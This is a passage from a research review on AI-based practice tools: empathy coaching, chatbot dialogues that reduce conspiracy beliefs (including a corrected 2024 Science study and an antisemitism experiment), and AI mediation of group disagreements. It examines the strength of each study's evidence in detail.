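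The simulated patients' behaviour probably explains this. They resisted suggestions, and both groups learned to make fewer clumsy ones. But the patients responded in much the same way whether or not the counsellor was empathic, so nothing in the conversation rewarded empathy. *IMBUE* (2024), an earlier system for rehearsing difficult personal conversations, gave a similar result with 86 people. Their skill ratings rose by 17.6% after one session with feedback and by 0.1% after simulation alone, a difference of 0.59 SD.

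The counsellors who only practised also became more confident in their listening skills while their empathy fell, which is a reason to discount studies that measure only confidence. For example, *Training Empathetic Communication Skills in Medical Students With a Role-Prompted GPT-4o Chatbot* (Müller, Lemberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that 162 medical students felt better prepared after one conversation with an AI patient, rating themselves 6.83 out of 10, up from 5.89. The study had no comparison group and did not test the students' skills. Some students also felt readier for a kind of consultation they had not practised, which looks more like a general rise in confidence than a new skill.

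Learners' opinions of the training can mislead in the same way. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, followed 25 psychotherapy students for five weeks and randomly varied the review exercise after each practice session. Students rated comparing their own replies line by line with the AI's alternatives highest, at 5.90 out of 7. Yet in the session after that exercise, the share of their replies containing a strong question was about 13 percentage points lower than after the most basic review. The researchers suggest that students may have been trying out approaches the study did not measure. With so few students and four skills tested, the difference could also be due to chance.

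### Tests with a human partner

The most rigorous test with people comes from medicine. Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, randomly assigned 51 clinicians and students to spend half an hour either practising with SOPHIE, an animated AI patient with incurable lung cancer, or reading about the same skills. SOPHIE's users received feedback after each of three exercises. Before and after the training, every participant held a video consultation with an actor who did not know which training they had been assigned. Four other actors rated the recordings without knowing the participant's training or which consultation came first.

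On a scale from 0 to 1, overall scores rose by 0.15 with SOPHIE and 0.06 with reading. For empathy, the gains were 0.14 and 0.07. But the SOPHIE group started lower. Its empathy score was 0.51, compared with 0.58 for the reading group, and both groups finished at 0.65. A group that scores low by chance tends to score higher on a second test even without training, so this may explain some of SOPHIE's advantage. The trial gives good evidence that people can use skills they practised with an AI when talking to a human the same day, and weaker evidence that the AI taught those skills better than half an hour of reading.

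Researchers have designed comparable tests for arguments at home and at work. In *Rehearsal* (2023), 40 people studied a video and a summary of ways to resolve conflict, and half of them also practised on simulated arguments. All of them then handled a conflict without help, opposite a researcher who did not know who had practised. This is the right kind of test, but with 20 people in each group it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 SD or more. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) compared a specialised AI coach with ordinary ChatGPT and with a handbook as preparation for negotiating a raise, a promotion or time off, giving everyone the same amount of time. Including the handbook separates the value of the advice from the value of talking it through.

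The longest training, and the clearest evidence that the skill carried over to conversations with people, comes from a trial with autistic participants who wanted help responding to others with empathy. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, by Koegel, Ponder and colleagues, describes how 15 people practised with a chatbot called Noora for four weeks while 15 others waited their turn. Noora makes a remark, such as a complaint about being tired, asks whether it is positive, neutral or negative, and then grades the user's reply. According to Stanford University's *AI social coach offers support to people with autism* (2025), the remarks came from a pool of 330 that the team had checked in advance, so the AI never invented one during practice.

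The test was a 20-minute conversation with a human. Dolan (2026) reports in *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* that the share of openings to which Noora users replied with empathy rose from about 17% to 51%, while the waiting group hardly changed. The groups were not fully randomised, however, because after a software fault the researchers dropped the first ten people assigned to Noora and matched ten replacements to the comparison group. The gap between the groups is wide enough that this probably does not explain all of it. The trial also excluded anyone who gave empathetic replies more than 60% of the time at the start, so it would be unwise to expect a threefold rise in people who already respond well.

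A second Noora study tested three autistic interns, aged 19 to 22, at the hospital where they worked. They began training at different times, so an improvement after each person's start date would suggest that the training had caused it. During ordinary conversation, job coaches mentioned things like making a mistake or feeling overwhelmed, and noted the replies. One intern went from responding with empathy about half the time to doing so 75% to 100% of the time, and the other two also improved. Three people are far too few to show how well the training would work in general, but this is the only one of these studies that looked for the skill in daily life.

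The randomised Noora trial tested people at the end of the four weeks, so it can't show how long the gains last without further practice. They may last, since gains held up over time when Koegel and colleagues earlier taught the same skill face to face, with clinicians giving feedback on recorded conversations.

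## Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In a debunking dialogue, an AI uses evidence to argue against a false belief that a person holds. Conspiracy theories can make people cold towards others because they usually accuse someone, sometimes a whole political party or religion. Several experiments have found that AI can weaken such beliefs, but researchers have less often asked whether the believer then feels or acts differently towards the people accused.

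### How a debunking dialogue runs

Participants first describe a conspiracy theory they find credible and the evidence or experience that led them to it. A language model condenses their answers into one statement, which they rate from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). For example, someone who thinks the moon landings were a hoax because the flag seemed to flutter might give 80 to the statement "NASA staged the moon landings, as the flag's movement shows."

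The AI receives the statement, the rating and the reasons, with instructions to persuade the participant that the theory is wrong. It begins by answering the reasons. If the participant mentioned the flag, it might explain that a horizontal rod along the top edge held it out. After three rounds of conversation, the participant rates the statement again. People in a comparison group talk to the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

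The researchers who developed the method also put a version online for anyone to try. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) describes it from the user's side. Most of the AI's messages ran to more than 400 words, while most of the visitors' had fewer than 50. Dollman found the AI friendly, like customer service, but rather evasive, and got its most convincing answer only by asking for the single most damaging piece of evidence. The theory they discussed was that Covid-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, which nobody has ruled out. The system checks whether a visitor has described a conspiracy theory, but not whether the theory is false, so the method can also talk people out of a suspicion that ought to stay open.

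### The 2024 experiments and their correction

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) introduced the method in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They reported that it reduced belief by about 20% among 2,190 believers. In their first experiment, the effect was still there when they asked participants again after ten days and after two months. Belief in theories that the dialogue had not covered also fell.

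In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about the data in the paper, which it had published. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the screening rules in the paper did not match those in the published analysis, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted a correction that September. In their updated archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the main analyses include 2,044 believers and still show a reduction in belief of about 20%.

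The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The errors therefore don't seem to threaten the main finding.

Results from the public website are much less reliable. Of the visitors Dollman analysed, 61% ended less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% ended more certain. The 17% can't be taken as the rate at which debunking backfires, because the website had no comparison group, its opening page challenged visitors to test their beliefs against an AI, and some visitors were probably teasing the AI. Visitors were also highly educated, and 68% leaned Democratic, so they were not typical of the people researchers most want to reach.

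### Removing one feature at a time

The effect may be so large because people defer to a machine that seems neutral, warm to one that listens politely, give in to the volume of text, or meet good counterarguments for the first time. To find out which of these matters, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed features of the dialogue one at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, and their second had 903 and used GPT-5.2.

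| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants told that the conversation was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participant's own evidence left out of the rated statement | 13.3 |
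| Belief rated before the participant set out the evidence | 10.3 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| One tailored message instead of a dialogue | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence and reasoning made a large difference. The AI still told participants that the theory was false, but belief fell by 3.8 points, about a third as much as in the standard dialogue. Among participants who started above the midpoint, 5.7% crossed to the "false" side of the scale, compared with 16.5% after the standard dialogue. Part of the 3.8-point fall may have nothing to do with the AI, since belief also fell slightly among people in the second experiment who talked about something else.

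The other comparisons are less precise than they look in the table. Those in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so a version that was a quarter less effective would probably have looked equally good. The larger second experiment could detect a difference of about 4.6 points between the single message and the full dialogue. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Continuing the conversation may therefore help somewhat, but most of the benefit comes from one good reply to what the person actually believes.

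Warmth and appeals to empathy do not explain the fall in belief. When the AI could not use evidence, it built as much rapport as before and made more appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked participants to think about people affected by the event, such as the victims of 9/11, but this had little effect on belief. The AI that only had to inform people made much less effort to build rapport (1.42 SD less), yet belief fell as far as in the standard dialogue.

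Costello and colleagues also found that beliefs changed more in conversations with more evidence and credible sources, while rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no clear difference. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because the researchers did not assign conversation styles at random and a language model scored them, but its results are consistent with the experiment's.

The coach in the previous section taught people nearly the opposite, to acknowledge feelings and hold back their own views. The two findings are compatible because the aims differ. A grieving friend wants to feel heard, while someone who doubts that fire could have brought down the twin towers has a factual question about how steel behaves in a fire. The results also don't show that manners are unimportant, because no one in the "debate" version argued with a rude AI. The researchers changed only what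 they told those participants and left the AI's instructions alone.

"Evidence" here includes specific facts, named sources and precise reasoning, which tend to appear together. In the first experiment, the AI made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation when told not to use evidence, compared with about 13 in the other versions. When it kept its replies short, it made about a third fewer claims of every kind than in the standard dialogue, with no detectable loss of effect. Choosing the right evidence for the person may therefore matter more than the amount, though no experiment has yet varied the two separately.

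The effect does not depend on thinking highly of AI either. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those one standard deviation below average in trust still moved 10.7 points more than the comparison group. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly with 955 people in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Participants who believed they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as those who knew it was an AI, and giving the AI a more human tone made no significant difference.

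So the label effect, which counts against supportive messages, does not seem to weaken arguments. But an AI wrote every message in this experiment. A real expert would need to have the relevant facts ready for whatever theory came up, and a relative would find that even harder.

### Events still unfolding

If evidence is what changes people's minds, debunking should be hardest in the days after a shocking event, when rumours spread and few facts are known. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tried debunking within two weeks of two such events. They recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 with such views about the assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

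Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI dialogue lowered people's belief in their own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. That is roughly half the effect on well-known theories in the second *Just the Facts* experiment. The dialogue also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of the facts known at the time. The list was the same for everyone, so the AI's advantage could come from answering each person's own reasons, the exchange itself, or both.

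When people knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, the AI relied less on facts and logic. It used more of its sentences to ask questions, point people to reliable sources, and explain that an unanswered question is not a sign of a plot. This complicates the account in *Just the Facts*, because it suggests that an AI can weaken a belief by showing how little anyone knows. But nobody tested the AI with each tactic removed in turn, so the few available facts may still have caused most of the drop in belief.

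The follow-ups asked about new events, which tested whether a dialogue about one plot makes people less likely to suspect another. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. Participants who had earlier argued with the AI had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second incident.

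The Kirk follow-up was less encouraging. About a month after the dialogue, 872 participants answered questions about a shooting and arson attack on a church in Michigan. Those who had argued with the AI were not significantly less likely to see a conspiracy in the attack (a difference of 0.5 points). They did score 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but that result was barely statistically significant, and there were signs that the dialogue had affected who returned for the follow-up. The Kirk results deserve more weight than the Trump results because the researchers preregistered only the Kirk experiment.

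A conversation that corrects one belief may not make someone better at judging the next claim. The title of *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) states the study's conclusion, which resembles the earlier worry that AI-assisted rewriting may leave people no better at writing alone.

### Claims of a stolen election

Beliefs about the 2020 US presidential election have proved harder to shift, perhaps because they are tied to a party and its leader. The two experiments in *Dialogues on Democracy*, run before the 2024 election, involved 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. After a dialogue tailored to their reasons, participants were about 4 points less sure of their own claim than people in the comparison groups, and 3.6 to 3.7 points less likely to think that fraud had changed the result. These effects are real but small,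 between 0.1 and 0.25 SD.

In the supplement to *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues also report a version in which the AI disagreed without giving reasons. In the second experiment, evidence clearly weakened participants' belief in their own claims more than disagreement alone did. The difference was only 1.3 points for the belief that fraud had changed the election result, and it could have been due to chance. People may have conceded that a particular story about ballots was wrong while still believing that someone stole the election.

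Other studies of the same belief have produced conflicting results. In *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, most people's views did not detectably change, and the AI sometimes drifted from its instructions or made unsupported claims. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) found that factual information raised Republicans' confidence in elections by 0.6 to 0.8 SD, an effect that lasted at least two weeks. The first study measured belief about the 2020 election, while the second measured trust in elections generally. Still, the second result suggests that the weak effects of the dialogues do not prove that partisans ignore facts.

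### From beliefs about people to feelings about them

People can stop believing a conspiracy theory about a group and still dislike its members. Hopkins and colleagues looked for this by measuring affective polarisation, which is dislike of people on the other political side rather than disagreement over policy. It was 0.6 points lower after the tailored dialogue in one experiment and 3.5 points lower in the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The larger estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 1, so a modest improvement is possible. In the Kirk experiment, the dialogue did not reduce support for political violence either, but few participants supported it to begin with.

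The most informative test concerns antisemitism, where conspiracy theories and prejudice are closely connected. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues ran the experiment, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, which was published by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 US adults who thought at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories was probably true. The most widely held was that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events.

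Participants explained their belief and then talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against the theory with some of them and discussed working from home with the rest. Some of the second group then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a dangerous conspiracy theory. This message made the study's purpose obvious without giving counterevidence, so the researchers could check whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

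People gave many different reasons for their beliefs. Among the 112 participants who discussed the "Great Replacement", the conspiracy theory that Jews are deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of the country, 60% of the distinct claims came from only one person each, so a leaflet could not have answered them all. The debunking dialogue reduced belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated conversation and by 9.3 points compared with the bare warning, so a wish to please the researchers can't explain most of the effect.

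Feelings changed much less. Participants also rated how favourably they saw Jews, from 0 to 100. After the dialogue, these ratings were only 0.95 points higher than in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be chance. But among the 266 people who started below 50, the difference was 7.33 points. The researchers had preregistered the test of whether the effect depended on people's starting attitudes.

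These two results are consistent. Nearly four in five participants already rated Jews at 50 or above, even though they believed an antisemitic theory. If the other 22% gained 7.33 points and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error of the overall result. Most believers, then, seem to have felt fairly warm towards Jews already, which left little room for correcting the theory to improve their feelings.

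Rabb and colleagues describe the gain in the unfavourable group as a 25% increase, which implies that the group's average started at about 29. A rise of 7 points would bring it to about 36, so the dialogue made these people less hostile but left them, on average, well on the unfavourable side. It also changed beliefs somewhat less among people who were most hostile to Jews or most convinced by antisemitic theories in general.

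This is still the best evidence that correcting a belief can improve feelings about a group. The AI was instructed to focus on facts rather than scold, whereas most earlier work on reducing prejudice relied on contact with the group or on imagining its members' point of view. It is uncertain whether facts would reduce other prejudices as much, since many don't rest on a specific claim that an AI could refute.

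### Two answers to how much lasted

Rabb and colleagues contacted everyone again 35 to 44 days later, and 896 people answered. Their results can give two very different figures for persistence.

Average belief in the debunking group was 82.3 before the dialogue, 67.4 straight afterwards and 70.3 about a month later. The simplest calculation compares the fall that remained with the original fall:

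(82.3 − 70.3) ÷ (82.3 − 67.4) = 12.0 ÷ 14.9 ≈ 80%

This overstates how durable the dialogue's effect was because, like the 70% in the earlier example of warmth towards a relative, it ignores the comparison group, in which belief had also dropped by the follow-up. The researchers attribute this drop to regression to the mean. They had asked participants about the theory each rated highest, and a rating picked for being high is likely to be lower the second time. Participants who rate a statement twice within a few minutes probably repeat their first answer, so the drop appeared only later.

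Using their preferred method, the researchers tested whether people who changed more at the time were still further from their starting point a month later than those who changed less. The coefficient was 0.49, where 1 would mean that all of the immediate change lasted and 0 that none did.

Suppose two people start at 80. After the dialogue, one falls to 60 and the other stays at 80. A month later, the person who stayed at 80 has drifted down to 74. With a coefficient of 0.49, the 20-point gap between them should have shrunk to about 10, which puts the other person at 64. That person has kept 16 points of the original 20-point drop, or 80%. But 6 of those points are drift that would probably have happened anyway, so only 10 can be credited to the change made on the day. The two calculations differ because only the second is meant to exclude drift.

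If 49% of the 13.1-point effect on belief lasts, about 6.4 points remain after a month. This estimate is less secure than a comparison of randomly assigned groups, because people were randomly assigned to the dialogue but not to how much it changed their beliefs. Those who changed most may already have been wavering. Careless ratings on the day could instead lower the 49% estimate, because an accidental change is unlikely to last. In their later work on unfolding events, Costello and colleagues treat results from the same method as only suggestive.

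When Rabb and colleagues compared the groups directly at follow-up, they still found a significant effect on belief. They did not find a significant effect on favourability among people who had started out unfavourable, even though, by the other method, 53% of the effect had persisted in that group.

The direct test was probably too small to show whether the effect lasted. It split 266 people over three conditions and lost about a quarter of them by the follow-up, which would have left some 65 in each. The immediate effect was 0.45 SD. Half of that would be about 0.24 SD, which takes roughly 270 people per group to detect reliably by the formula given earlier. The researchers adjusted for starting attitudes, which makes the test more sensitive, but probably not by enough. There is good evidence that the dialogue made hostile participants feel warmer that day, but only a hint that they still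 felt warmer a month later.

### Plans, posts and conduct

All these results are survey ratings. Some of the experiments also asked participants what they would do. Costello and colleagues (2024) reported a shift in intentions connected with the conspiracy theory, and their corrected analysis of intentions to protest uses only one survey wave. In the second election experiment, participants' stated likelihood of voting did not change significantly, though most were already almost certain to vote.

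*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to observing behaviour. It reports four experiments with 3,996 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. An AI can also argue people into such beliefs, but a debunking dialogue greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote. Writing a post is an act, and not repeating an accusation spares the people accused. However, nobody saw these posts on social media, and participants knew that researchers would read them.

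None of the studies observed how participants treated members of the group the theory accused. Rabb and colleagues found a 7-point rise in favourability but measured no behaviour, so their study does not show whether those participants would be fairer to a Jewish colleague, or would object when a friend repeated the theory they had just given up.

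## Helping people who disagree understand each other

A debunking dialogue assumes that the user is wrong. That makes sense when the user claims the moon landings were faked, but most disagreements are different. Two people who argue over the voting age, or over who should pay for a broken fence, may both have their facts right but want different things. A good result would then be for each to understand why the other thinks as they do, whether or not anyone changes sides.

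Researchers have tried using AI to mediate between people by drafting a statement for a group, preparing its members to talk, or intervening in a dispute. They have also tried having AI play the opponent, so that people don't have to argue with a real person.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

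A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, usually with reasons. One language model generates many possible group statements from all the opinions, for example 32. A second model predicts how each person would rank the statements, based on what that person wrote. The machine then holds an election with the predicted rankings as ballots, using a ranked-choice rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

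The group sees only the most successful drafts and ranks them itself. Everyone then criticises the top statement, again in private, and the machine repeats the process with the criticisms added. Each person ranks the revised statements, then chooses between the top original statement and the top revision. One question takes about 15 minutes.

The simulated election seems to be the most important part. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests that removed parts of the system, the election contributed most to people's approval. An ordinary summary can be accurate and still include a sentence that one member of the group would never sign, and the predicted votes help filter out such drafts.

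The criticisms helped too. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran 50 more groups in which some revisions came from a version of the machine that was not given the criticisms. Participants gave higher rankings to the revisions that used their criticisms.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine's advantage was modest,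 and the human mediators were amateurs. They also had no round of criticism, so the test doesn't show how well they would have done after hearing objections.

Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The researchers measured division by asking participants before and after the process whether they agreed with a position, and taking the difference between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. A higher score means less division. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and if one of the two changes sides, it scores 60. Groups were less divided after AI mediation, but groups whose members only shared their opinions with each other were not.

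The AI mediator's first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave the minority more than its proportional share, so it did not produce agreement by ignoring the minority. Participants still moved towards the majority's position. Someone who began in the minority might therefore find more of her reasoning in the final statement even though fewer people now shared her conclusion.

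### Agreement without meeting

The participants wrote and voted in private and never talked to each other. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues that people who deal only with a machine are not deliberating. In Sætra's view, people come to see the values behind an opponent's position, and develop trust and respect, through the friction that the machine removes. Sætra adds that the researchers measured agreement and endorsement but not participants' attitudes towards each other. The machine might have found wording that everyone could accept without making them think any better of each other.

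The first complaint is partly about how to define "deliberation". The second matters more for how people treat each other, because a group can become less divided over the voting age without anyone learning why the others cared about it.

The political scientist James Fishkin has described how hard it is to combine wide participation, equal influence and careful discussion. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI that can process a very large number of written opinions might make this easier. They limit the AI's role to finding common ground among those opinions, and assume that other systems or human moderators would gather the opinions and run any live discussion.

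People can still meet under this arrangement, so the machine need not replace human contact. But the arrangement itself doesn't show how participants come to see each other. If they respected each other more after using the machine and meeting, researchers would still have to find out which of the two caused the change.

### Talking to an AI before talking to people

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a different approach, in which AI talked with each person before a group discussion but took no part in the discussion itself. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. In about a third of the groups, each member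 first spent seven minutes with a chatbot. In another third, members answered similar questions alone in writing, and in the rest they watched an unrelated video. Each group then had a ten-minute text chat.

The chatbot's instructions were to help people explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It had to keep its replies to two or three sentences, take no side, and neither praise nor criticise the user's position. It could raise a point from the other side, but not a series of objections, because that might make people defensive.

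One participant supported the Medicaid rule because they believed people who want help should contribute to society. The chatbot asked how this fitted with the fact that people may need to be healthy before they can work. In the group chat, the participant still thought the logic was sound, but said the rule might unfairly hurt people who were too ill to work.

A language model scored every message on qualities such as giving reasons, engaging with counterarguments and looking for compromise. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.31 SD higher than the video groups and 0.27 SD higher than the groups that had reflected in writing. The gain was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed, where it was 0.38 SD over the video. Writing alone did not detectably improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did.

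This is carry-over, because a conversation with AI changed how people then wrote to real opponents, though only a few minutes later. There is good evidence that the chatbot improved the argument as a whole, but much weaker evidence that it made people more respectful. Across all the groups, none of the separate scores for respect rose significantly. Only the quality of people's reasons improved significantly, and only in comparison with written reflection. When human raters checked 108 messages, their total scores broadly matched the model's (a correlation of 0.70), but their scores for respect towards the groups affected by a policy hardly matched at all (0.05).

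Participants also rated how much they could empathise with someone who held the opposite view, and how well they understood that person's reasons. The table shows the chatbot group's advantage in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Before the discussion | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Empathy for opponents** | | |
| Compared with written reflection | 0.15* | 0.15* |
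| Compared with the video | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| **Understanding opponents' reasons** | | |
| Compared with written reflection | 0.17* | 0.13 |
| Compared with the video | 0.16* | 0.13 |

The effects were small, and the researchers treated them as exploratory. The chatbot did not clearly raise empathy before the discussion, since its users showed barely more empathy than people who had watched a video. They also showed more than the writers, but this may be partly because writing alone slightly lowered empathy, and that drop could be due to chance.

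According to one sentence in the paper, neither advantage was significant after the discussion, but the full results show that the empathy advantage over written reflection was still significant. The advantage in understanding lost significance but hardly changed in size, so this is weak evidence that talking to people had made the chatbot's help redundant.

The evidence on opinions is clearer. Before the discussion, 30% of chatbot users had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. The video group then changed their ratings more during the discussion, and by the end the average change was similar, at 0.73 points on a seven-point scale for the chatbot group and 0.79 for the video group. The chatbot seems to have prompted some of the rethinking that would have happened anyway once people met. When people are already going to talk to each other, its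 main benefit may be a better conversation.

In groups where everyone started on the same side, opinions became more extreme during the discussion, whether or not the members had prepared with the chatbot. Extremity rose by an average of 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.04 in mixed groups. The groups were not formed at random, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the topic and people's starting views.

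Everyone in a group had the same preparation, so the experiment can't show whether one well-prepared person improves a discussion with people who haven't prepared. One-sided preparation is more common in everyday life. For example, a woman who talks to a chatbot before a difficult family dinner can't expect her relatives to have done the same.

### Stepping into a dispute

People in a heated dispute may have no patience to reflect beforehand. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested AI that intervened during the argument. Each of 164 people played an online seller whose customer claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The customer wanted a refund, both sides had posted bad reviews of each other, and either could ask for an apology.

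Some disputes had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had none. Both kinds of mediator had almost the same instructions and could see what each side cared about most. The customer in every dispute was played by an AI, but the sellers learned this only afterwards.

| Outcome | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
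| Disputes in which someone walked away | 47% | 58% | 54% | No |
| Seller's negative emotion, before and after a mediator's message (0 to 1) | 0.24 to 0.18 | No clear change | No clear change | Yes |
| Seller's positive emotion, before and after a mediator's message (0 to 1) | 0.09 to 0.14 | No clear change | No clear change | Within the AI group, but not between groups |
| Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | Not applicable | Yes |
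| Combined value of the deal when both sides could gain | Higher | Lower | Not compared | Borderline |

In the condition without a mediator, the researchers measured emotion around the points where the AI would have intervened. This helps separate the effect of a mediator's message from people's tendency to calm down on their own.

The AI's suggestions were also more specific. In one dispute, it proposed a full refund if the customer returned the jersey and paid the postage, or a partial refund if the customer kept it, with both sides updating their reviews. One human mediator told the pair only that they would both have to compromise. A trade-off can leave both people better off when they care about different things, for example when the customer mainly wants the money back and the seller mainly wants the bad review removed. In disputes like that, sellers did significantly better with the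 AI than with a human mediator, but the difference in the two sides' combined result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

The emotion result warrants some caution because a language model scored the emotions from the text. Its scores correlated moderately with human raters' scores for anger (0.58) but not for fear (0.03), which counted towards the total for negative emotion.

With 50 to 59 disputes in each condition, the study could reliably detect only differences in walk-away rates of about 27 percentage points or more, so those rates are weak evidence either way. The study provides reasonable evidence that an AI can make an angry person's next message less angry. We still don't know whether AI helps two people settle a dispute, because no seller faced a human customer and the human mediators were novices.

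### An opponent that listens

AI can also argue the opposing side. People may find this easier than facing someone who disagrees with them, but what they learn could apply only to arguing with AI.

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel report two experiments with 1,035 US adults. Participants rated their views on gun regulation, the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit and energy policy, then discussed the issue on which their views were most extreme. The chatbot, based on GPT-4o-mini, argued against them in one of several styles. A blunt version showed no openness to the user's view. A listening version made similar counterarguments but acknowledged the user's points, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A comparison group chatted pleasantly with the same AI about firefighters.

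Both styles made people's opinions less extreme by about the same amount, 0.27 to 0.28 SD more than the chat about firefighters did. This fits the debunking experiments, in which rapport did not clearly affect how far beliefs moved.

Listening did affect how people felt about their opponents. Participants' warmth towards a person who disagreed with them on the issue rose 0.23 SD more after talking to the listening chatbot than in the comparison group, who chatted about firefighters, and 0.55 SD more than in the group who talked to the blunt chatbot. This suggests that the blunt chatbot left people colder towards opponents than the firefighter chat did. Participants also rated whether such a person was selfish, mean or open-minded. The blunt chatbot had no detectable negative effect on these ratings, and the listening group's were 0.31 SD more favourable than those of either other group.

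Evidence that corrects a false accusation may be enough to soften hostility, as it was among the most hostile participants in the antisemitism experiment. In an ordinary political argument, how the evidence is presented also seems to matter. Average warmth rose by only about 2 points out of 100 across all the groups. Hruschka and Appel's effects look larger than they would on the original scale because they were calculated from changes in people's ratings, which usually vary less than the ratings themselves.

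People who used the listening chatbot were also more willing to talk to a human opponent in future than people who used the blunt one (0.29 SD). Hruschka and Appel did not compare the listening group with the firefighter group on this measure, so some of the difference may be due to the blunt chatbot making people less willing.

### Arguing the other side

Teachers often ask students to argue against their own opinion, and classroom studies suggest that this reduces polarisation. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the exercise also works with an AI partner. The participants were 527 Americans who identified as Republicans or Democrats. Of these, 469 debated or discussed an issue such as postal voting with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, and the other 58 wrote an essay alone, either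 for or against their own view. The chatbot always took the opposite side to the one the participant had to argue, so people told to defend their own view heard the other side's case, while those told to play devil's advocate heard their own view defended.

Afterwards, participants reported how well they had been able to see the other side's perspective. Among those who defended their own view, the people who had argued with the AI reported 0.74 SD more understanding than the essay writers. Among the devil's advocates, the AI group reported 0.53 SD less understanding than the essay writers.

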